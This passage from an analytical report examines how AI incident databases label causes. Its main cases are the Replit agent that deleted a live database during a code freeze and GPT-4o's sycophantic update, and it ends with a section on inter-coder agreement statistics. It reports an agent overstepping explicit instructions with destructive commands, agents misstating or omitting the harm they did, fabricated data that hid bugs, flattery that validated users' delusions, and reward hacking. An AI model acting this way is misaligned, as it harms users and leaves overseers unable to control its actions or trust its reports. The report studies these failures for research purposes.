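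Lemkin also asked the agent to score the severity of what it had done, and it rated it 95 out of 100. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had the agent write a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team. Models will apologise even for things that never happened. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a user reproaches ChatGPT for recommending a giraffe as a company's chief executive, and it apologises, although it never gave that advice.

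The confession still has some value because parts of it can be checked. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted live data, and the successful rollback disproved the agent's claim that it had destroyed every version. To test whether the empty queries contributed to the deletion, Replit could rerun the agent from just before it issued the destructive command, with queries that return normal results, and see whether it still issues the command. The claim that the agent "panicked" can't be checked, so a coder could reasonably record the empty queries as a possible trigger and leave out the panic.

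Agents' accounts of themselves can also understate the harm they did. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and ran current models in them. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of the 136 sessions in which it did harm, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. The researchers therefore did not count an agent's own account as evidence of cause.

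OpenAI has been training models to confess to bad behaviour, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* reports that they admit to it most of the time. Researchers can measure how often these confessions are accurate and decide how much to trust them. Lemkin had no such figure for Replit's agent, and he later told Fortune that he should have challenged its account of the deletion.

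### What the databases recorded

The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* says the agent "Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze". This describes what the agent did and how that related to its instructions, but doesn't attribute a motive. The headlines of the attached news stories are much less restrained. Two use "goes rogue", and the others use "told fibs galore", "lies to cover its tracks" and "Lies About It". In the incident description, the editor wrote that the agent "incorrectly claimed" that rollback was impossible, which leaves open whether it was lying.

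The record is labelled only under MIT's taxonomy, not GMF or CSET, and a language model chose the labels. They are subdomain 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness), with "AI" as the entity, "Unintentional" as the intent and "Post-deployment" as the timing. The model's input probably included the source reports' language about lying and going rogue, but the model still labelled the failure as incapacity rather than misalignment.

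The record's list of implicated systems includes vague entries such as "LLM-integrated code assistant" but omits both Claude models, so anyone searching that field for Claude would miss the incident.

The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* gives a more dramatic account. Its machine-written summary states that the agent "fabricated data to cover up the error". The rationale attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse", and a sentence later to malfunction alone. It is hard to see who misused the system, since Lemkin didn't want his data deleted. Malfunction is also an odd explanation for a cover-up, because a system has to work well enough to hide something.

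A bigger problem is that the OECD's wording suggests the agent invented data to hide the deletion. Before he discovered the deletion, Lemkin was already complaining that fake data was hiding bugs. The agent also created a database of about 4,000 fictional people. The Register doesn't date this, so some fabrication could have come later, but nothing in the dated posts connects the fabrication to the deletion. The rationale also refers to "permanent data loss", although the rollback worked.

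Other writers have also changed the account of the incident. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* states that the agent denied erasing the database, but Tom's Hardware reports that it admitted this when Lemkin asked. *SNARE* (2026), a paper on overeager coding agents, cites the AIID record as an "incident post-mortem", which wrongly implies that the AIID investigated the incident. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) is more careful. It reconstructs the event from the OECD record and marks the model's reasoning as "opaque" because that record contains none of it.

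### The shared database

The best-documented cause is that development work and the live application used the same database. SaaStr calls this the biggest issue in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* and admits that it had never imagined the two would share a database. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express that developers could previously separate them, but had to set this up themselves (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025).

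The freeze was only an instruction. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a written rule isn't a real boundary if the system can still carry out the prohibited action. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the Replit deletion with two from 2026, at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived because of backups or snapshots that the agent couldn't reach.

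Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the shared database. They gave agents a software project under a code freeze and asked them to fix a broken search. The project's tests used the live database and recreated one of its tables on every run, so an agent that ran the tests to check its fix would wipe 1,206 records. In a control version, the tests used a temporary database. Across five current models, agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

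This supports the view that the shared database made the loss possible, but the control can't be used to tell why an agent acted as it did. With a temporary database, live data would be unharmed whether the agent knowingly defied the freeze or misunderstood what the tests did. The results also depended on the model. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 repeated sessions, and when the researchers ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their makers' own coding products, both stopped to ask for permission.

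A coder would need the database configuration and the agent's access settings to settle this point. Replit's statements come close to supplying them, but they don't explain why the agent broke the freeze. Even if the agent believed it was working on a disposable test database, Lemkin had told it not to change anything.

### Did the agent misunderstand?

A capability failure would explain the false statement about rollback well. Masad said that the agent lacked the proper internal documentation, and a model without documentation will often give a confident wrong answer. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide did describe rollback as covering database changes, but the agent may not have had access to it.

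The deletion could be the same kind of mistake. If the agent got empty results, it might have concluded that a table was broken and recreated it, expecting to lose nothing. Or it might have run a test with a destructive side effect, as in the rebuilt version. The second explanation is more plausible because Lemkin found that Replit couldn't guarantee that running a unit test wouldn't delete a database.

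In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added a note to the output of the agent's tools in several of the rebuilt incidents, naming the danger and its consequence. For Replit, they wrote that the tests would drop the live database. Across these incidents, each of the five models did harm in 85% to 98% of sessions without a note. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other four models in at most 62%. A neutral note of the same length made little difference. Many of the agents apparently hadn't recognised the danger, but some had. In 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead even with a clear warning immediately beforehand. Lemkin had not used any of the five models.

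The main evidence against a simple misunderstanding is that the agent broke a freeze more than once, which misjudging one command wouldn't explain. SaaStr reports that it kept changing code during freezes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Some of those warnings may not have concerned the freeze, because The Register quotes the same figure just after describing the fictional people. The agent may have lost the instruction between sessions, or kept it and given it little weight.

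The agent's full log could show that it had lost or misread the instruction, which would support coding the deletion as a capability failure (7.3). That code would be hard to defend if the agent had instead written that the command would erase live data and that it had no permission to run it.

### Was it hiding something?

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades deception by the steps an agent took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence.

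The false statement about rollback is poor evidence of concealment. The agent had already admitted the deletion when asked, and the statement made the damage sound worse than it was, whereas an agent trying to hide a mistake would probably minimise it. The agent could have been trying to stop Lemkin from investigating further, but missing documentation is a simpler explanation, and Replit confirmed that the documentation was missing.

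The fake data is much better evidence of misalignment. If Lemkin's description is accurate, the agent repeatedly produced data and reports that made broken software appear to work. We would expect this from a system that had learned to make its work look successful, but not particularly from one that merely wrote bad code. However, Lemkin inferred the agent's purpose from the results he saw, and coding agents also fill unfinished applications with sample data for innocent reasons. A model can also report that a test passed because it never ran the test.

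To check his inference that the agent faked data to hide bugs, an investigator would look in the log for a failed test that came before the agent reported success. The investigator could then rerun the task and tell the agent that the user already knows about the bug. If the inference is right, the agent should produce less fake data.

### Is 7.3 the right label?

MIT's tool can assign only one subdomain to the whole incident. Its choice, 7.3, is probably right for the claim about rollback but may well be wrong for the fake data. The deletion did the most obvious damage, so the label should be judged mainly on that, and there 7.3 is a reasonable guess that no published log supports. It is still a better guess than 7.1, the subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals, because nobody has identified an aim that deleting the database would have served.

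Replit's fixes don't help to show whether the agent was confused or defiant, because a separate database protects live data in either case. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the registry best equipped for this kind of case. It lists the deletion among 487 records, with fields for an agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the safeguards around it. But the analysis excludes the field for tool privilege because too few records had usable entries. That field would cover excessive access, the only cause of the deletion that Replit has confirmed.

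People decided how the databases were arranged, which also makes the "AI" label under Entity open to question as an account of the cause. But MIT defines Entity by what is "presented as" the main cause, and headlines about an AI going rogue clearly presented the AI that way, so the label accurately describes the press coverage.

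## How sycophancy and reward hacking are coded: the GPT-4o rollback

In the Replit case, the only explanation for the deletion came from the agent itself. Eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a much rarer kind of explanation, an account of what in its training of GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic. A coder could use that account to fill in a cause field with more confidence than usual, but none of the main databases seems to have a record of the event.

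### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise, some of which appear in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary for policymakers. In one example, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. In another, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

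By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

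For example, suppose the main signal gives honest criticism of a bad business plan 8 points and flattery 5, while users' ratings give the criticism 3 and the flattery 9 (these numbers are invented). If the main signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, criticism wins by 7.5 to 5.4. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, flattery wins by 6.6 to 6. This can happen without the developer wanting flattery or changing how either signal scores a response.

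Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on those.

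### How firm is the explanation?

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. Neither account describes the most direct test, which would be to train the same model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and see whether the flattery disappeared. Georgetown Law noted that by July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

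A competing explanation is that the sycophancy came from the system prompt rather than from rewards. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier prompt reportedly told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the later one reportedly told it to avoid flattery. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If the prompt caused most of the sycophancy, GPT-4o was partly following instructions.

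The prompt probably wasn't the whole cause, because OpenAI restored the old model even after changing the prompt. But the company also said the new prompt had removed much of the harm. OpenAI could separate the effects of the model and the prompt by running the old and new models with each prompt and comparing how flattering their responses are. Without those results, a coder could reasonably record the reward change as a probable cause and the prompt as a possible contributor.

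### No record of the rollback itself

Atherton's roundup for April and May 2025 lists 83 new AIID incident numbers, and none is for the rollback. The editors were recording chatbot incidents at the time, including Incident 1031, dated 19 April, in which a user alleged that ChatGPT allowed a suicide letter without any crisis intervention. The rollback was also missing from the incidents shown on the AIID's *GPT-4o* page in December 2026.

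Web searches found no OECD or AIAAIC record of the rollback either, though they could have missed an entry with an unexpected title in collections that large. MIT's tracker takes its records from the AIID, so it is unlikely to have one.

The gap is more surprising at the OECD, because its hazard category requires only a plausible route to harm. The monitor does include the same behaviour in a laboratory setting. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) covers a study of how five chatbots responded to simulated psychosis, in which GPT-4o was one of three that often reinforced the delusions. The machine-written rationale includes the claim that use of Grok, another of the three, "has directly led to harm", although the psychosis was simulated.

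### Flattery that nobody acted on

The AIID probably has no record of the update because of its harm threshold. The update satisfies the first two of the editors' five questions, since its exact dates and the system involved are known. It less clearly meets the requirement for harm or near harm, which the database describes as harm "realized in the real world". A user who laughed at ChatGPT's praise for a silly business plan was not harmed. An editor would normally treat that reply as a product error or an issue, like an invented citation that a lawyer catches in a draft.

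Even the alarming examples may not qualify as incidents. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and got them. If someone with a real eating disorder had become ill because of the same reply, an editor could have recorded it as an incident, even though the model would have behaved the same way.

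The update seems likely to have harmed some people. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and if one in a million of them acted on bad advice because of the update, that would be 500 people. An editor can't create an incident from that estimate, because the AIID needs a source for a specific event.

The threshold may not be the whole explanation, since the AIID includes some faults that affected a whole product. In Incident 1072, from May 2025, Grok reportedly inserted content about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions. The incident's title names no individual victim. An editor might still distinguish it from the GPT-4o case, because racial propaganda can do harm just by reaching readers, whereas flattery usually does harm only once someone believes it or acts on it.

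### The lawsuits and their dates

The databases do record GPT-4o's sycophancy once someone has been badly hurt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1569* (2026) concerns Michael Lines, a Californian who had told ChatGPT about his bipolar disorder. According to his complaint, GPT-4o agreed for weeks that he was Jesus, spoke as if it were divine too, and did not steer him away from suicide when he raised it. He survived a suicide attempt on 28 March 2025 and sued OpenAI on 1 July 2026. The editor created the record three days later, with one Reuters article and a link to the complaint. The page shows no taxonomy labels.

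Atherton places this incident in a group of 11 incidents involving chatbots and "interpersonal, self-harm, or violence risks". The group also includes a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT allegedly helped someone plan. If the allegations are true, the shooting involved misuse and the Lines case may have involved misalignment, but Atherton groups them together because it sorts incidents by type of harm.

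The OECD also classifies these lawsuits by harm, not by cause. Its record of the Lines case, *ChatGPT-4o Allegedly Exacerbates Bipolar Disorder, Leading to Self-Harm* (2026), lists the harm type as "Psychological" and the task as "Interaction support/chatbots" and "Content generation", but has no field for why the chatbot agreed with him. According to the record's rationale, the lawsuit and reported facts confirm the harm, and ChatGPT's role was "pivotal", although that role is still only alleged in the lawsuit.

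A February 2026 entry, OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, combines eight lawsuits and lists psychological harm and death. Its rationale includes the phrase "overly validating responses", which describes sycophancy without linking it to any reward. A separate entry, OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026), covers another plaintiff, a student named Darian DeCruise. Because some entries cover one person and others cover several, the number of entries doesn't equal the number of people harmed.

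The one cause that OpenAI has published cannot explain all these cases. The faulty update was in use for only about five days, and some of the cases fall outside that period.

| Case | Timing in the records | Could the April update explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Lines | Weeks of conversation, ending on 28 March 2025 | No, it came out almost four weeks later |
| Adam Raine, aged 16, who died by suicide (Incident 1192) | Months of use before 11 April 2025 | No, it came out 13 days later |
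| Alexander Taylor, killed by police (part of Incident 1106) | April 2025, with no day given | Unclear |
| Allan Brooks, a Toronto man with delusions about mathematics | 300 hours of conversation over 21 days | Not on its own, because the conversation lasted much longer than the update |

The details about Brooks come from OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), whose summary doesn't include the date of the conversation.

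If a coder wrongly blamed Raine's death on the April update, readers might assume that OpenAI removed the cause when it withdrew the update. But OpenAI restored the preceding version, which was probably the one in use when Raine died.

Earlier versions of GPT-4o could have had a similar fault. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time. There is also some doubt about when thumbs ratings began to affect training, because OpenAI described them in its first account as a routine part of shaping its models and in its second as an additional signal introduced in this update. Without knowing how OpenAI trained the March version, a coder should record the training-level cause of the Lines case as unknown and cite the April account only as a hypothesis.

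Atherton did name sycophancy in a roundup for June and July 2025, when discussing Incidents 1106 and 1151. He described chatbots as mirroring a user's worldview "in order to sustain engagement". OpenAI's account supports a slightly different purpose, since the new signal rewarded approval of individual replies, not time spent talking. People may well spend longer with a chatbot that flatters them, but that could be a side effect.

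### How the taxonomies would code the rollback

If an editor did create a record of the rollback, the three AIID taxonomies would keep very different amounts of what OpenAI disclosed.

| Taxonomy | Likely labels | Where the reward change would appear |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: "Chatbot"; failure causes: "Misaligned Objective" and "Tuning Issues" | In the failure causes, with a passage from OpenAI's account as evidence |
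| CSETv1 | Not designed or deployed to do harm; autonomy level 3, because the user decides what to do | Nowhere |
| MIT | "AI" or "Human" as the entity; "Unintentional"; one subdomain | At most indirectly, through the subdomain |

GMF handles this case best. Coders can assign both failure causes, so they don't have to choose between misalignment and bad tuning. They should probably mark both "potential", since OpenAI only believed the reward change was to blame. A CSETv1 coder would first have to find a harm, and even if they found one, the record would have no field for its cause.

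Under MIT's taxonomy the coder must choose one subdomain, and at least four are defensible under the definitions on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page:

- **7.3, lack of capability or robustness**, if the coder thinks that the model failed to notice when a user needed honesty or help.
- **7.1, AI pursuing its own goals**, if the coder thinks that the model had learned to seek approval.
- **5.1, overreliance and unsafe use**, which covers users who trust an AI system too much or become emotionally dependent on it.
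- **3.1, false or misleading information**, which covers systems that inadvertently give people inaccurate beliefs, such as the belief that a bad plan is brilliant.

The last two describe what happened to the user, so they would fit whether the model had a flawed reward, a bad prompt or neither. Subdomain 5.1 suits the lawsuits better than the rollback, since five days is a short time to become dependent. MIT's model also seems to use it rarely. The AIID page lists 948 of the 988 labelled incidents under five other domains, which leaves at most 40 for all of domain 5.

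Subdomain 7.3, which covers unreliable systems, is a weak choice because the update pleased people in the trial, as its training had rewarded it for doing. The description of 7.1 fits better because it covers misaligned behaviour that developers introduce through mistakes in training. But the title of 7.1 also attributes goals to the system, and OpenAI's account doesn't establish that it had any.

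The entity is just as debatable. "AI" fits because ChatGPT wrote the replies. "Human" fits because OpenAI chose the reward signals.

### Was it misalignment?

OpenAI instructs its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Goldman also cites a Stanford paper that defines sycophancy as a form of misalignment. The trial supports this view, because the model was good at something OpenAI didn't want.

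Others saw an ordinary engineering mistake. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, called it "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* blamed lapses in quality control. On this view, OpenAI gave one signal too much influence and then undid the change. The episode can be explained without assuming the model had an aim, because a model can habitually agree with users without choosing its words to win approval.

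A chatbot's agreeableness may reveal little about its training. In Incident 622, an older record on the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT* page, a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 because a user had instructed it to agree to almost anything.

Georgetown Law goes further than Adler and calls the GPT-4o case reward hacking. The term fits in a broad sense, since OpenAI presumably wanted the ratings to measure whether replies were useful, and the model earned high ratings without being useful. But the case differs from that of a coding agent that rewrites its tests. The agent finds a way to score well that its developers overlooked, whereas OpenAI gave users' approval more weight and got a model that users approved of. "Specification error" describes the GPT-4o case with fewer assumptions.

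The underlying disagreement is about whether GPT-4o selected replies because they would please the user. Researchers could test this in situations where agreeing with the user would not win approval. They could give the model a conversation history in which the user has repeatedly rewarded blunt criticism, and then have the user propose a bad plan. A model that seeks approval should criticise the plan, while one that agrees only out of habit should praise it.

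Adler warned that training a model not to flatter people might only teach it not to do so "when it'll be obvious", which suggests another test. Suppose OpenAI penalised gushing praise and the model stopped using it, but still rated bad plans higher when it knew the user had written them. That would be evidence of an aim, because the model would have found another way to flatter the user.

OpenAI reported neither test in its accounts, so the evidence that GPT-4o had acquired an aim of its own is much weaker than the evidence for a flawed reward, which is fairly good. A coder who chose 7.1 would be recording both the flawed reward and the acquired aim.

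### Entries about reward hacking

The databases contain few entries that are recognisably about reward hacking or gaming a test, and there is no reliable way to count them all. No field in the AIID's taxonomies isolates the behaviour. Subdomain 7.1 mentions it, but covers other kinds of misalignment too and contains at most eight incidents. Searching by text finds at least three entries across the AIID and the OECD monitor:

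- Incident 65 in the AI Incident Database is OpenAI's video-game experiment from 2016. The description says only that the agent "did not act in the way intended", which would also be true of an agent that played badly.
- The AIID holds an article by Time (2025), "When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats", as Report 4851. The title attributes both a belief and a motive to the system.
- OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) mentions that the agents discovered reward hacking strategies during a research task. It is the only one of the three with "reward hacking" in its title.

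All three concern experiments or research, which the AIID's current rules tend to keep out of the incident collection. The editors have already applied those rules to some old entries. According to a test copy of the database, they downgraded Incident 21 to an issue because it no longer met the criteria. That entry concerns a 2016 contest in which chatbots did little better than chance. Incident 65 is also a laboratory finding with no apparent victim. If the editors reviewed it in the same way, the AIID could lose its clearest numbered example of reward hacking.

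Sycophancy is easier to find by name, at least at the OECD. OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026) covers studies of several chatbots and has the word in its title. But titles are free text, so a researcher searching for "sycophancy" could easily miss the Lines record, whose title and summary refer to validating delusions, which is the same kind of behaviour.

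Researchers who study reward hacking have better sources than incident databases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites benchmarks built to catch cheating, METR's risk report and Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents. METR's collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, takes 21 of its 24 publicly documented cases from Anthropic's safety reports and the other three from an OpenAI blog post. A company's share of the cases in such a collection depends more on how much it publishes than on how often its models cheat. METR also warns that the public material on a case is often very limited.

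Incidents that the databases file under other categories may also involve reward hacking. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agents were mainly looking for a way to fool a scorer. A researcher searching incident descriptions for "reward hacking" would find the attack only if an editor had later added that motive to the description.

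## How consistently coders assign the same labels

A coder who reads OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback could justify choosing any of at least four MIT subdomains, so two careful coders might well choose different ones. If that happens often, a count of causes partly reflects who did the coding. Researchers check for this by having people label the same records separately and measuring their inter-coder agreement. The published figures show fairly modest agreement about causes when coders rely on press reports, and none measures whether coders can tell malfunction from misalignment.

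### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of records on which two coders chose the same label. It can be misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two coders read the same 100 records and each marks four as misalignment, but only two of their choices overlap. They agree on 96 of the 100 records, but on only two of the six that at least one of them marked as misalignment.

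| | Coder B: misalignment | Coder B: something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: misalignment** | 2 | 2 |
| **Coder A: something else** | 2 | 94 |

They agree on 96 records, so their raw agreement is 96%. Most of that comes from records that neither would have considered marking. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If each coder had picked four records at random, the chance of both marking a given record would be 0.04 × 0.04, and the chance of neither marking it would be 0.96 × 0.96. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of these, 0.9232. The observed agreement was 0.96, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

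The coders' agreement on the label itself was 50%. Each coder applied it to four records, and the other coder also applied it to two of those four. This is the most useful of the three figures for someone who wants to count misalignment.

A coder who never used the label would still match Coder A on 96 of the 100 records, but their kappa would be 0. Similarly, MIT's classifying model hardly ever chooses subdomain 7.1, so it could have high raw agreement with human reviewers without being able to recognise misalignment.

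Some researchers think kappa is too harsh on rare labels. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports percentages instead for this reason. If the label had applied to about half of the records and the coders had still disagreed on only four, kappa would have been 0.92. The objection is reasonable, since the coders may have been equally careful in both cases. But the same number of disagreements makes the count of a rare label less reliable, and raw agreement doesn't show this. Reporting agreement on the label itself avoids most of the dispute.

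Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that also works with more than two coders and with missing labels. By convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones.

### MIT's pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative tested its tracker's labels in a pilot published in June 2026. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the source reports for 10 incidents and classified each one under five taxonomies. They followed the same instructions as the language model and could not use outside knowledge. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels, which MIT used to evaluate eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using.

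MIT used a weighted kappa for the two taxonomies whose categories have a natural order. This measure penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. For the other three taxonomies, MIT relied on exact matches.

| Taxonomy | Ratings compared | Measure | How the models did with the original instructions |
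|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 (10 types of harm per incident) | Weighted kappa; 0.31 between the humans | Several matched or beat the human level |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa; 0.56 between the humans | Four of the eight scored below 0, worse than chance |
| Causal | 30 (3 fields per incident) | Exact match | All were comfortably above the human level |
| Domain | 10 | Exact match | Most were close to the human level |
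| Subdomain | 10 | Exact match | Those below the human level were short by about one incident |

On the scale that MIT used, 0.31 is "fair" agreement and 0.56 is "moderate". In an earlier check, Mylius estimated in 2025 that the tool's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's in about 20% of incidents. If two humans also differ this much, as the low figure for severity suggests they might, some of those gaps may not be errors by the tool.

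MIT improved the results for the EU risk level by rewriting the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where their labels differed from the human consensus, and proposed five clarifications. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level on every taxonomy. But MIT developed and tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so they might work less well on new ones. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

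The comparison also favours the models, because MIT compared each model with the reviewers' consensus but compared the reviewers with each other. Suppose a field has two possible answers and each reviewer independently gets 80% of incidents right. The reviewers will agree on 68% of incidents. If their discussion then settles every disagreement correctly, the consensus will be right 96% of the time. A model as accurate as one reviewer will match that consensus about 78% of the time, so it will score about 10 points higher than the reviewers without being more accurate than either of them.

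### What the pilot shows about causes

MIT concluded that the causal taxonomy was the easiest for the models after pooling results for its three fields, entity, intent and timing. Timing is easy because nearly all incidents get the same label. The AIID's labels put 958 of 988 incidents after deployment, so a coder who always chose "Post-deployment" would nearly always be right. If the two reviewers agreed on timing in all 10 incidents but on entity and intent in only six each, their pooled agreement would be 73%, which would not show that they disagreed on intent in four of the 10.

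The pilot barely tests the choice between subdomains 7.1 (AI pursuing its own goals) and 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness). MIT chose one incident from each of its seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. That gave it two incidents from domain 7 (system safety and failures). At most eight of the 261 incidents in that domain are labeled 7.1 on the AIID's site. If MIT had drawn its two at random from those 261, the chance of getting at least one from 7.1 would have been about 6% at most.

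Ten incidents are too few to measure agreement precisely on any single field. If two reviewers agree on seven of them, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 40% to 89%. MIT acknowledges this and treats differences of one or two incidents between models as noise.

A larger random sample would solve that problem for common labels but not for 7.1. The current model assigned 7.1 to eight of 988 incidents. At that rate, a random sample would need about 3,700 incidents, more than the AIID contains, to include 30 with that label. Researchers would do better to select records that might involve misalignment, such as those in which an agent broke an instruction, and mix them with ordinary failures.

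### Agreement is not accuracy

If a model's labels match the human consensus, that shows the model interprets reports much as the reviewers do. When a report omits the cause or misstates it, the model and the reviewers will make the same mistake. For example, two reviewers and a model could all have read Anthropic's July account of Claude's attacks on real companies and labeled the cause a configuration mistake. Their labels would still have matched perfectly after the company withdrew that diagnosis.

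Coders can also agree because they share a habit. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on failures in measuring AI systems, reports a kappa of 1.00 after an engineer at Meta labelled 20 incidents without seeing the author's labels and matched all of them. In two of the incidents, a system had invented legal advice or citations. The paper attributes both to hallucination, which has its own class, but both coders labelled them by their consequence, legal liability. The author treats the perfect score as strong evidence that the classes are unambiguous, but for someone studying causes, both coders gave those two incidents the wrong kind of label.

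Expert approval has a similar weakness. In *Advancing AI Incidents Classification* (Chen, Do and colleagues, 2025), two experts scored classifications of AIID incidents without knowing whether GPT-4 or a person had made them. GPT-4 averaged 7.73 out of 10 and the human coders 7.17. The experts scored GPT-4 on 11 incidents and the humans on nine, so a few easy incidents could account for the difference. Even a reliable difference would show only that the experts found GPT-4's labels more reasonable.

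Self-consistency is even weaker evidence, because a model that put every incident in 7.3 would score 100%. MIT ran each model three times on each incident. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the five taxonomies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least, averaging 69%. Low consistency is still a problem, because an incident's label then depends on which run someone saved.

For a field with only one right answer, the rate at which two coders agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, but no lower limit. When they choose different labels, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of records, their average accuracy can't be higher than 85%, though it could be far lower.

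### CSET's separate records

CSET may have the best data for measuring agreement on AIID incidents, since two annotators independently classified each incident and the database stores their records separately. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels, compared with the 10 in MIT's pilot. They mention that annotators' labels still varied, but no one seems to have published an agreement figure.

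The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page lists the annotator's definitions, which are the same as Annotator 1's, but no coded values. To calculate agreement, a researcher would have to download the database and match the annotators' records by incident number. Krippendorff's alpha would be a better measure than Cohen's kappa if different pairs of people coded different incidents.

The three fields that come closest to describing a cause are the technology's link to the harm, the intent of the people who developed or deployed it, and its level of autonomy.

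A few disagreements could produce a low kappa for intent, because deliberate harm may be rare in these records. In CSET's first taxonomy, coders chose "Deliberate or expected" for only 4 of 100 incidents, the same rate as in the worked example. Review before publication could also make the agreement figures too high. According to the AI Incident Database, colleagues reviewed the annotations, and if annotators changed their answers as a result, agreement would be higher in the published records than in the original ones.

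Even if coders agreed perfectly on all three fields, that would not show whether the databases can record misalignment, because coders would probably give the same answers for the delivery robot's crash and Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company.

### Agreement in academic studies

Academic researchers have measured agreement on causes more directly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD monitor. Tang and colleagues studied logs of developers working with coding agents. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) had coders check whether workplace incidents in the AIID came from a mismatch between the system and what workers wanted. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), on systems with several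 AI components, and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), on outages in services that run AI models, both used engineers' records of technical failures.

| Study | What the coders judged | What they worked from | Cases coded twice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | Public reports | 150 | Alpha 0.73 |
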